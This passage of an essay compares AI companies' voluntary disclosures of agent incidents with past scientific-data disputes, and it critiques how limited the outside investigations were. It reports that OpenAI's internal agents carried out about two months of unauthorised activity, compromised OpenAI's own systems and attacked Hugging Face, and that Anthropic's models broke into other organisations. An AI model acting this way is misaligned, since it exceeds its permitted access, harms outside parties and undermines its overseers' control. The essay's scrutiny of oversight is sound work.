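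OpenAI also let two METR researchers and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish what they found. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a system for reporting them.

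Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have shared material that nobody outside could have demanded, unlike anything in the tobacco or Vioxx cases. In May 2026, METR published a report on misaligned behaviour by AI agents that the four companies were using internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, and the report described 44 incidents.

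There are two reasons for caution. Some of the disclosed incidents had victims who could have spoken up themselves, so the companies might not have been able to keep the incidents secret for long. The disclosures were also voluntary, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told the *New York Times* that he couldn't be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because companies don't have to report such incidents.

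According to Wiblin, Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from making AI companies publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part of the bill. Even a company that is sincere about disclosing its failures may prefer to choose which ones it discloses.

### Six days with the transcripts

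Needleman's accusers had two days with his data, and the investigators at OpenAI had six days in total. OpenAI invited them for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and the company gave them more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts. By comparison, the Health Effects Institute spent three years rechecking Harvard's study of air pollution.

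Ajeya Cotra, of METR, said the team learned some of the most important things, such as the complex way the agents had organised themselves, only on its last day there. The team also had to use AI models to read the transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called that analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it, and Greenblatt joked that the investigation was a "slop-vestigation". A company that wanted to discredit the report could quote both men. The criticism would be relevant, but the team relied on AI partly because it had so little time, and OpenAI had set the terms.

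OpenAI also set the scope of Redwood Research's investigation, which covered only part of the roughly two months of unauthorised activity that ended in the attack. Greenblatt says OpenAI counted 7 to 13 July as the incident, while Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the *Times* that the investigators had arguably missed the most important part, in which the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months, in less depth.

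METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. This would give them access closer to what Joel Schwartz had to Needleman's data. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also want to protect their intellectual property.

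Other conditions are better than they were for the earlier scientists. According to thezvi, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about AI agents at a Senate hearing within months of the Hugging Face attack, whereas Gurkirpal Singh and John Buse waited years to be heard. The California attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI.

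The same kinds of proceedings made Merck's and Syngenta's files public, and these began much sooner. It is uncertain whether they will do the same for OpenAI's files. Government investigators can keep what they collect confidential. The lawsuit could make internal messages public through discovery, but a court must first accept that the group has the right to sue.
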